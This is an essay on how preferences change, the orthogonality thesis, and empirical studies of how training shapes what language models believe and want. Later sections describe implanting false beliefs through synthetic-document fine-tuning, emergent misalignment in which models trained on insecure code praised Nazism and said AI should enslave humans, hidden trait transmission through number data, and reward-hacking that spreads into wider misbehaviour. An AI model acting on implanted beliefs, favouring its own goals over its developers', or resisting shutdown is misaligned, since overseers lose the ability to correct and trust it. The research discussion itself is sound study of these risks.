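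### Acquiring a taste on purpose

People can try to change their own tastes. Bertrand Russell observed that we may prefer bridge to poetry but think it better to prefer poetry to bridge. According to Arielli, someone in this position can act as if she already had the taste, expose herself to poetry repeatedly, and spend time with people who love it. She can also change how she thinks about poetry by comparing it to things she already likes, concentrating on its good points, or looking for words that make it more appealing. The motive can also be a partner's tastes, as in Arielli's example of a horror film fan who wishes he loved romantic comedies and didn't miss horror.

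The experiments on juice and cheese suggest that repeated exposure can change what people like, at least for a while. Arielli doesn't promise success, since some inclinations are too deeply rooted in our biology to shift easily. A person who tries to decide what to like is doing deliberately what usually happens without a plan, and Arielli admits that this resembles self-deception.

Many people would find it inauthentic to change one's own tastes on purpose. If our tastes make us who we are, someone who trains herself to like what her boss likes seems to betray herself. Arielli replies that our existing tastes already come from biology, upbringing, the media and other people, so there is no untouched "true self" to betray. He would rather ask whether a person has reflected on the influences on her tastes and tried to direct them.

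This explains convincingly where tastes come from, but reflection doesn't always make a change welcome. Arielli describes an admirer of modern art in Nazi Germany who pretends to despise it, grows tired of pretending, and eventually changes her tastes. She knows why she is pretending and has good reason to. Her new taste resembles an adaptive preference, and the problem with it seems to be the threat that made her pretend.

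### When an AI system can change what people want

Recommendation systems and chatbots can also change what their users want, so their designers have to decide which of a user's preferences to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a separate reward function for each state of mind. Each function assigns a number to every action the AI could take, based on how the person would rate it in that state. The states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from human feedback don't separate them.

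In one of their examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and if it leaves him alone, he is normal. Normal Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and seeing conspiracy theories at 100. The table gives the totals for three rounds, starting with normal Bob.

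| Whose ratings count | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's in each round | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

If Bob's ratings in each round count, the AI does best by accepting −100 in the first round to gain 200 in the next two. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time are close to this case. Standard chatbot training, in which people rate finished answers, is closer to using the ratings at the end, which could reward flattery and deception.

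Using Bob's initial ratings protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would try to keep him one. The rule also fails for Derek, in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

A better formula would not fix this. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on her couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energetic, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the normal Bob against the conspiracy theorist, but with the energetic Diana against the tired one, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

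Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, we can conclude that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best for him only if we can compare the ratings of his different selves and add them up. Isaacs questioned the same assumption in Pettigrew's rule. Bob could also manipulate the ratings. If the normal Bob knew the rule, he could rate conspiracy theories at −1,000 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response.

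Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw. An AI could serve the preferences a person would have developed without it, but then it would not help him improve them, and it would still push Derek into poetry. It could consider only the next moment, but clickbait can work immediately. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every self the person might become would find the result at least as good as inaction. For Bob and Diana, that means doing nothing, which protects Bob but also stops Diana's trainer from training her. The same rule would often prevent teaching and therapy. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

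Later work has mostly widened the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment as merely satisfying the preferences people express doesn't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population instead of a single user, and examines how the effects of aligning AI closely with people's preferences depend on who influences whom, how much people differ and how fast their circumstances change. It also cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who think alignment should regulate how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. A regulator would still need grounds from outside Bob's and Diana's ratings for treating them differently, such as whether conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy.

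## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what preference change does to it

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and still treat people as raw material. If the thesis is right, designers who are unsure which of Bob's preferences to serve can't build the most intelligent AI possible and count on it to work out what he ought to want.

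### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational person must also have sensible goals. Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind any pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and might schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. But if his final goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, his indifference to pain on Tuesdays would make him very bad at achieving it.

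The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes an agent 20 years to check.

The Humean theory of motivation would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it implies that new beliefs can't motivate an intelligent agent without a separate desire. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motives its beliefs create. Believing that kindness is good might give the paperclip maker some motive to be kind, but it would make paperclips anyway. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs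 that are supposed to motivate on their own. Third, an agent's mind might be so unlike ours that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, even though it still reliably produces paperclips.

The first of these possibilities is doubtful if wanting something is just believing it good. The paperclip maker would have no separate desire that could override its beliefs about value. It would want paperclips because it thought they were good, and would stop wanting them if it learned they weren't. Bostrom would have to rely on agents that never discover such mistakes, or that don't have wants in our sense.

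### Four claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others standing. It helps to separate four:

1. **Possibility.** For more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
2. **No extra cost.** Such an agent needn't be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires.
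3. **No correlation.** Among the agents that actually come to exist, knowing how intelligent one is tells us nothing about its goals.
4. **Stability.** An agent's final goals stay the same as it becomes more intelligent.

Bostrom and Armstrong defend the possibility claim. Armstrong argues from what denying it would imply. Suppose there is a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. Then a human society that desperately wanted to design a highly intelligent agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. The society also could not pursue the goal effectively on its own. Armstrong thinks this conflicts with everything we know about human nature, since people will work towards almost anything if someone pays or threatens them enough.

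A person who makes paperclips at gunpoint wants to survive, not to make paperclips, so this example doesn't yet give us an agent with a strange final goal. Armstrong answers by putting the gunman and the victim into one machine, where a simple program counts paperclips and punishes a human-level AI whenever there are too few. We could argue about whether the whole machine wants paperclips for their own sake, but it would behave very much like one that did.

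The orthogonality thesis is a modest claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The paper treats the thesis as one of several premises in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, so someone can accept the thesis and still reject the conclusion.

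Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that an agent can pursue any goal with no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of paperclips, and we would remember to eat and do scientific research along the way. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to plan at least as well. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, are hard for any agent, but that doesn't count against the thesis. The strong form would be false if the AI needed a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and this blind spot made it worse at planning than a person who only wanted the money.

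The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and goals in practice, as Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). The word "orthogonal" can suggest otherwise, because statisticians use it for variables that are uncorrelated. Engineers could produce such a correlation if they take more care over the goals of more powerful systems, which they may do because hardly any of them want to build something that kills them.

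Human examples don't settle whether intelligence correlates with good goals. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists and mathematicians ranging from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. This list shows that a brilliant person can have terrible goals. To find out how often, we would need to count all scientists, not just the famous ones, and compare them with other people of their time.

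In his argument for goal-content integrity, Bostrom gives a reason for agents to keep their goals, which bears on how stable those goals are. Armstrong sets stability aside and asks which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not how an agent moves from one to another.

### Which claims changing tastes affect

Ruth's history is mainly a problem for stability, because if an AI's wants changed with experience as hers did, we couldn't assume that it would keep the goals it started with. But not every such change has much to do with intelligence. Ruth went off coffee because of a stomach bug, which didn't affect her intelligence.

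Goals can be unstable and still be uncorrelated with intelligence. Suppose 50 AI systems want to make paperclips and 50 want to make drawing pins. They all become much more intelligent, and half of each group switches to the other goal. Now 50 systems have changed their final goals, but there are still 50 with each goal, so knowing that a system is highly intelligent doesn't help us guess which it wants to make. If all the drawing-pin makers had switched and none of the paperclip makers had, intelligence would predict the goal perfectly. The correlation depends on whether learning pushes different agents in the same direction.

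Much of the evidence about people suggests that preference change often doesn't lead them to want the same things. Migrants from Punjab and Kerala kept different tastes in food for decades, and East and West Germans still disagreed about the state long after reunification. Their different experiences can explain this without supposing that one group was more intelligent than the other. Two equally capable AI systems would presumably also come to want different things if their wants depended on what happened to them. Preference change therefore counts against the idea that goals are stable, but it can support the idea that intelligence and goals are independent.

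Preference change even helps Armstrong argue that AIs with strange goals are possible. He suggests giving an AI the goals of an actual human, making them as malleable as ours, and rewarding the AI for moving further in one direction. An AI that started with a saint's goals might become more saintly than any human has been. He also thinks that an AI at all like a human would soon adopt goals it had at first pursued only under threat, as some hostages come to side with their captors. Neither method would work if goals were rigid.

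It would take much more to show that no agent could keep a strange goal. A strange goal is possible if even one design could keep it, and a designer could try to put the goal where learning can't change it. In the standard account of the salt experiment, the rats' wants changed overnight, but the innate rule that determined what rewarded them stayed the same.

Preference change is a problem for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis if some goals are harder to keep than others. Arbital allows that the strong form would fail if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing paperclips, while an agent that cared about all sentient beings had no such difficulty keeping its goal. If learning were equally likely to change any goal, the paperclip goal would be at no disadvantage.

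### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that growing intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge. She doesn't think agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

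One of Taylor's arguments starts from the limits of real agents. Textbook decision theory describes an agent with consistent preferences who works out the expected utility of every option. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that this theory assumes knowledge and values vary independently, so we can't use it as evidence that they do. Taylor adds that nobody could do all the calculations in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents rely on shortcuts and often have inconsistent preferences.

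Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay 10p each time to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea, and it has lost 30p. A more intelligent agent would notice the problem and give up one of the three preferences. Its intelligence would change what it wants, but its favourite drink could still be tea, coffee or juice, depending on which preference it gave up.

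Taylor finds a similar pattern in logical induction, a method of estimating how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved or disproved it. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, and two programs may settle on different probabilities for them. But each program keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit its other beliefs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If values are like this, differences between agents can last forever, but we can't identify which part of an agent will never change.

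Learning also changes the concepts in which agents think about their goals. A medieval doctor whose final goal is to keep her patients' four humours in balance might learn that there are no such humours. She could then start to care about her patients' health, their comfort or the balance of actual chemicals in their bodies, but her original goal doesn't determine which. Taylor thinks that something similar could happen to the concept of a paperclip, which is natural for minds like ours but awkward for an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Researchers have proposed ways to translate old goals into new concepts, but Taylor finds them unsatisfying. Still, translation is often easy enough in practice, and people who learn chemistry usually go on liking coffee.

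More thought can also reveal that two things people value differently are alike in every way that matters. For example, someone may believe that a copy of her made from different atoms wouldn't be her, and then learn that physics doesn't distinguish one carbon atom from another. Taylor observes that such arguments are more popular with people who have thought a lot about the subject, and she expects a superintelligence to find more of them. Their popularity is only weak evidence about intelligence. People who spend years on puzzles about identity choose to do so and read many of the same books, so they might agree even if the arguments were bad.

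Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other, as they did for Ruth and Nadia, who would pack the same picnic drink for different reasons. Intelligence affects beliefs, so if we can redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs, intelligence probably affects values too. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky's example relies on the same substitution. We find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky asks us to imagine believing that aliens will pay for them.

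But we could choose beliefs that no amount of intelligence would correct, such as a belief that aliens in another universe will reward us long after we die. Taylor anticipates the reply that some beliefs might be as independent of intelligence as values are supposed to be. She doubts that we can separate those beliefs from the rest and regards this argument as weaker than the one about limited agents.

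She also gives an example in which an agent's goal affects how hard it is to make the agent capable. Suppose researchers train a program to play the video game Minecraft and reward it only for beating the game. In practice this fails. A program rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to beat the game, even though that isn't quite what its trainers are rewarding. With this method of training, some goals therefore produce more capable agents than others. The strong form can still be true, because it doesn't apply to every design. Arbital gives a similar exception, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl, which can easily be made to pursue a reward signal but not to pursue making diamonds.

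Wei Dai pointed out in reply to Taylor that her thesis makes little difference to whether we should worry about an AI's values. As long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and only some of the possible outcomes are acceptable to us, it still matters which one we get. Taylor doesn't claim that a superintelligence would be good. If anything, obliqueness makes the designer's job harder, because the AI's goal would have to start out exactly right and then change in the right way.

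### Would competition favour some goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, goes further than Taylor by predicting a direction. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that agents under selection come to want what their instrumental drives aim at, such as self-preservation and resources. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and that a superintelligence needn't share human morality, but argues that agents who value intelligence and keeping their options open as ends in themselves will tend to beat agents who don't.

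The argument depends on how much a goal like making paperclips holds back an agent that keeps it. Every time the paperclip maker revises its theory of the world, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It also has to refuse changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive. Even a small disadvantage could matter in the long run. Suppose a rival starts with the same resources and doubles them every year, while the paperclip maker multiplies its own by only 1.9. After 20 years the rival has about 2.8 times as much, and after 100 years about 170 times as much.

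The usual reply is that the paperclip maker could put off making paperclips and spend a century on science and growth, because that would lead to more paperclips in the end. It would then behave much as its rival does. The essay grants that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means, but denies that this settles which agents will win. That is fair, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage keeping a goal would be. If the paperclip maker only had to remember what it wanted, the disadvantage might be close to zero.

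An agent that values intelligence for its own sake may face the same problem. It will revise its theory of the world, and it will have to decide what counts as becoming more intelligent. There are endless branches of mathematics, and two agents could explore different ones. Competition also doesn't always favour the most intelligent. Ants are among the most successful animals on Earth, and a world where simple programs could copy themselves using very few resources might favour agents more like ants.

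The essay uses humans as evidence that intelligence transforms goals. Evolution gave us urges to find food, mates and status, but people went on to build monasteries and rockets, and some ruined their lives over chess. However, monks, rocket engineers and chess players want very different things. This seems to fit Taylor's view, that values change without converging, better than the idea that minds generally come to value intelligence.

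The essay acknowledges a strong objection to its argument, which is that a paperclip maker might need to win only once. If it became powerful enough to stop any rival from arising, selection between agents would end. The essay replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which take intelligence. But needing intelligence for these tasks doesn't mean the winner would want it for its own sake, so the objection seems to stand.

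The essay lists results that would count against its argument, including that highly capable systems keep their original goals through major changes in their concepts, and that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Both concern what happens to agents under training and competition, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so a defender of the thesis can accept the whole argument. Someone who understood intelligence well enough might still build a paperclip maker in a universe where it had no competitors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, but a defender can give the same answer, since we needn't build an AI by evolving it.

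That answer defends the thesis by making it less useful for prediction. To predict what AI systems will probably want, we have to look at how they will come about, and the possibility claim doesn't help with that.

### Clever agents and convenient preferences

An intelligent agent might also influence its own preferences. Suppose Ruth passes a bakery on her way to work. She knows that if she buys one pastry, she will probably come to crave them and buy hundreds, so she never goes in. A less thoughtful neighbour tries one and is soon eating a pastry every morning. If clever people regularly avoid inconvenient cravings and cultivate useful tastes, then a person's preferences are some evidence of how clever she is.

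This could easily create a correlation between intelligence and tastes. But Ruth decides which tastes would be convenient by asking what they would do for her health, her budget and other things she already cares about. An equally clever neighbour who wanted to become a pastry chef would go in and try everything. The paperclip maker, if it could have tastes, might cultivate one for metallurgy. Intelligence would help each of them acquire tastes that suited their final goals, but it wouldn't give them the same final goals.

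But a taste that starts as a means can become an end. Ruth first wanted to like espresso for the sake of the company, and she might later drink it alone because she loves it. An agent that kept cultivating useful wants could gradually acquire final goals it didn't start with. A sufficiently careful agent would foresee this risk and avoid it, unless the new wants were useful enough to justify it.

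### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Many people's first objection to the paperclip maker is that something so intelligent would realise that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that humans can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with other kinds of learning. If so, we couldn't easily remove an AI's moral abilities without damaging its general intelligence.

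Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that these arguments concern abilities, not goals. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still not care what it ought to do. It could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to replace it. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win and has no reason to change that goal, because if he did, he might join the other side.

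The reply explains why an agent wouldn't choose to change its goals, but people often change theirs without choosing to. The children who came to dislike Mapletoff ice cream had no reason to make themselves dislike it, and the outgoing person who read about a death didn't decide to stop enjoying company. If learning could change a superintelligence's wants in this way, the change could happen even if it did nothing for its old goals. To keep those goals, the superintelligence would have to foresee the change and know how to prevent it.

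Dung considers the related objection that humans regularly revise their final goals. His first answer is that we could count basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as our real final goals, and we don't revise those. Like Stigler and Becker's way of keeping tastes fixed, this makes stability partly a matter of description, which is a weakness. His second answer is that AI systems may differ from us. Designers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to do very well by almost any reward function. A program may become superhumanly good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles for ever, and its skill doesn't lead it to do anything more worthwhile.

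This is some evidence that skill and goals can vary independently, assuming that a program learns to pursue what its designers reward. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of very broad abilities. Perhaps only some reward functions could train a system to handle every kind of real-world problem, in which case its abilities would limit which goals it could have.

A more ambitious objection comes from Olle Häggström, who combined three views that many philosophers find plausible:

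1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know at least some of these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Moral realism and moral internalism are two of the premises from which it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

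Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, and even if its moral judgments did motivate it, a stronger desire could override them, as in Bostrom's example.

Dung argues that the objection fails even if the strong version of internalism is true. Internalists accept that some people talk expertly about right and wrong without caring about either, but say these people aren't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because they lack real competence with moral words. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. As with Pigden's Martian mantis, denying that the agent makes genuine moral judgments wouldn't change what it does. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent could be superb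 at planning but lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truths fully.

To turn people into paperclips, a superintelligence would have to outwit them, which would require predicting their behaviour. Because their behaviour depends on their moral beliefs, it would need to know what they believe is right. But it could know this without itself grasping what is right, just as an anthropologist can predict that a family won't eat pork without thinking that eating pork is wrong.

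Armstrong considers what would follow if all superintelligences converged on one morality or a few. Designers with immoral goals would see this coming and try everything they knew to prevent it, and they would all have to fail. It is also unclear why goals that escape their designers' control would converge rather than vary. If someone built an oracle, an AI that only answers questions about the world, a less intelligent AI that wanted paperclips could ask it which plan would produce the most. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who believes in convergence therefore has to explain why nobody could ever build the oracle.

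These arguments are strong against the claim that every superintelligence must be moral, but much weaker against the claim that most will be, which might be true because their builders want them to be moral.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Myers and Everett tested whether people assume that more intelligent machines are more moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. In a pilot study with 331 people in the United Kingdom, some read an expert's optimistic account of how intelligent AI would become, and others read a pessimistic one. Those who read the optimistic account expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, and also more dangerous.

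Two further pilots, with 362 and 332 people, tested whether people simply feel well disposed towards wonderful technology they read about. Participants first rated an AI comparable to current systems, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. After an increase in intelligence, they rated the AI as both more moral and more dangerous than before. An increase in morality made them trust it more.

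Across the nine studies, people expected a more intelligent AI to know more about right and wrong and also to care more about it. Dung says that the greater moral motivation doesn't follow.

These results are about what people believe, so they don't show that the belief is false. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to companies' efforts to train systems to behave well. People may therefore be roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and their trust would be misplaced if someone released a highly capable system without that training.

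## Whether training changes what language models believe and what they want separately

Researchers can copy a language model, train each copy on different text and compare the results, which they can't do with a child. They can therefore aim some training at what a model believes and some at what it wants, and check whether changing one also changes the other.

### What it means for a model to believe or want something

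Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or desires at all. In a limited sense that doesn't require feeling anything, a model believes a claim if its answers are consistent with that claim across many tasks and wordings, and it wants an outcome if it regularly chooses options that would bring that outcome about.

Even these limited senses are hard to keep apart. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes philosophers who think that beliefs and desires are dispositions, and that we can't specify what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning her desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses animals to illustrate a further, practical difficulty. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can work out where it thinks the food is by watching where it goes. With a language model we are unsure of both what it believes and what it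 wants, as we were with Ruth and Nadia's picnic drinks. If a model only converses, it is also hard to distinguish talking from acting. When it writes that it would resist being switched off, that might be a choice, or just a prediction about what AI systems do.

### Training on false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right temperature is about 350°F. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

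The new beliefs were tested in three ways. First, the model did tasks where the implanted fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. Second, it was told that its training had included something false, and another model argued with it for four turns. Third, a simple classifier was trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then applied to the implanted fact.

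Most of the beliefs passed. The model used them in its work, defended them in the debate, and represented them internally more like truths than like falsehoods. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), hardly weakened the implanted beliefs of another model, Qwen3-32B. But beliefs that contradicted basic science were fragile. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

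Putting a false fact in the prompt worked less well, because the model usually gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept any facts inside a special tag. These models did better than models with an ordinary prompt, but gave in to push-back more than models trained on documents about one fact.

A model that sets the oven to 450°F has changed a derived preference, as Ruth did when a friend convinced her that coffee would keep her awake. It may still want the cake to turn out well. But Slocum and colleagues measured only beliefs, so we don't know whether the model's choices about unrelated matters changed.

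If wanting something is believing it good, these results also make it harder to assume that a clever system would reason its way out of a strange goal. A false belief about what is good might survive as well as the one about cakes, or it might be as fragile as the one about gravity if it conflicted with enough of what the system knew.

### Training on descriptions of AI systems

Some of the facts a model learns are about itself or things like it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), and varied only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. A third was trained on ordinary text plus stories, news articles and papers about AI systems behaving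 badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus similar documents about AI systems behaving well. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

The models then answered questions that each offered two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

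| What the model read about AI | Questions like those in the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So text that mostly described what AI systems do changed what the models chose to do. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so this was not a pure test of factual belief. The models may also have been predicting what an AI assistant would choose. Leibo and colleagues' theory is that people act by asking what someone like them would do, and on that theory, making such a prediction would differ little from choosing.

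The benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI survived further training in conversation and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on that text chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text.

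Of the four claims called the orthogonality thesis, this result counts mainly against stability, since what the models learned about AI changed their inclinations. It fits the possibility claim well, because models with similar abilities had very different inclinations. Adding the favourable documents lowered scores on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points on average. However, these models were far from highly intelligent, and a tendency to pick one of two answers is much less than a final goal.

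There is also evidence that training a model's reactions, which aren't quite wants, can change its beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an experiment with six beliefs about the self. After training on first-person reactions that fit one of these beliefs, three models chose that belief 19 to 22 percentage points more often than before. The particular belief influenced their choices about twice as much as its positive or negative tone did, so the training did more than make the models generally gloomy or cheerful.

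### Bad habits that spread

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant gave the user code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to praise Nazi ideology and claim that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers like these to 20 percent of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

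A similar model trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. That model learned the same skill as the one that changed, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the change on its own. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal. Self-perception theory is a similar idea about people.

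Training a model on tastes can have the same effect as training it on insecure code. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to express unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Several became broadly misaligned, and further tests indicated that the cause was the unpopularity of the tastes. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his favourite soup and composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Ruth could come to love atonal music without becoming less kind, so these results probably reflect how models learn from text rather than a general link between odd tastes and bad values.

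Models may not always change by inferring something about who they are. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A list of numbers gives no reason to want anything, so this looks more like the way the babies got used to carrots before birth than like persuasion.

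According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Training on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad eliminated the spread. What the models had learned about cheating therefore affected whether it led to bad values.

In a related experiment that changed only the prompt, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two ways of showing a model the same eight pieces of bad advice. Of the model's scored answers to other questions, 32 to 34 percent were misaligned when the advice appeared as answers the assistant had already given, compared with about 1 percent when it appeared as documents. The advice had little effect unless the model seemed to have given it. Similarly, people in the choice blindness experiments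 came to prefer faces they wrongly believed they had chosen.

### How far the change spreads, and why

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think emergent misalignment is closer to ordinary generalisation than to the model adopting a bad character, which is how researchers often explain it. Before the harmful training, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each test question resembled its activity on the training examples. The closer the resemblance, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training (average absolute rank correlation 0.73, across 12 combinations of model and data). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, they found no such pattern of similarity.

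Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before the narrow training helps predict how it will answer afterwards. If this is right, the training changes the model's responses most on questions that resemble what it has practised, rather than replacing one complete set of values with another.

The size of the effect also varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write insecure code before their other answers got worse, so stopping training early avoided the wider misalignment while preserving an average of 93 percent of the new skill. Based on a model with 32 billion parameters, Betley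 and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models with 13 sets of harmful training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and scored each change as

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that behaved badly 20 percent of the time before training and 60 percent afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. These results don't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model had only 70 billion parameters and most of the data wasn't code. On the eight questions Betley and colleagues used, training on insecure code produced an average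 misalignment rate of zero.

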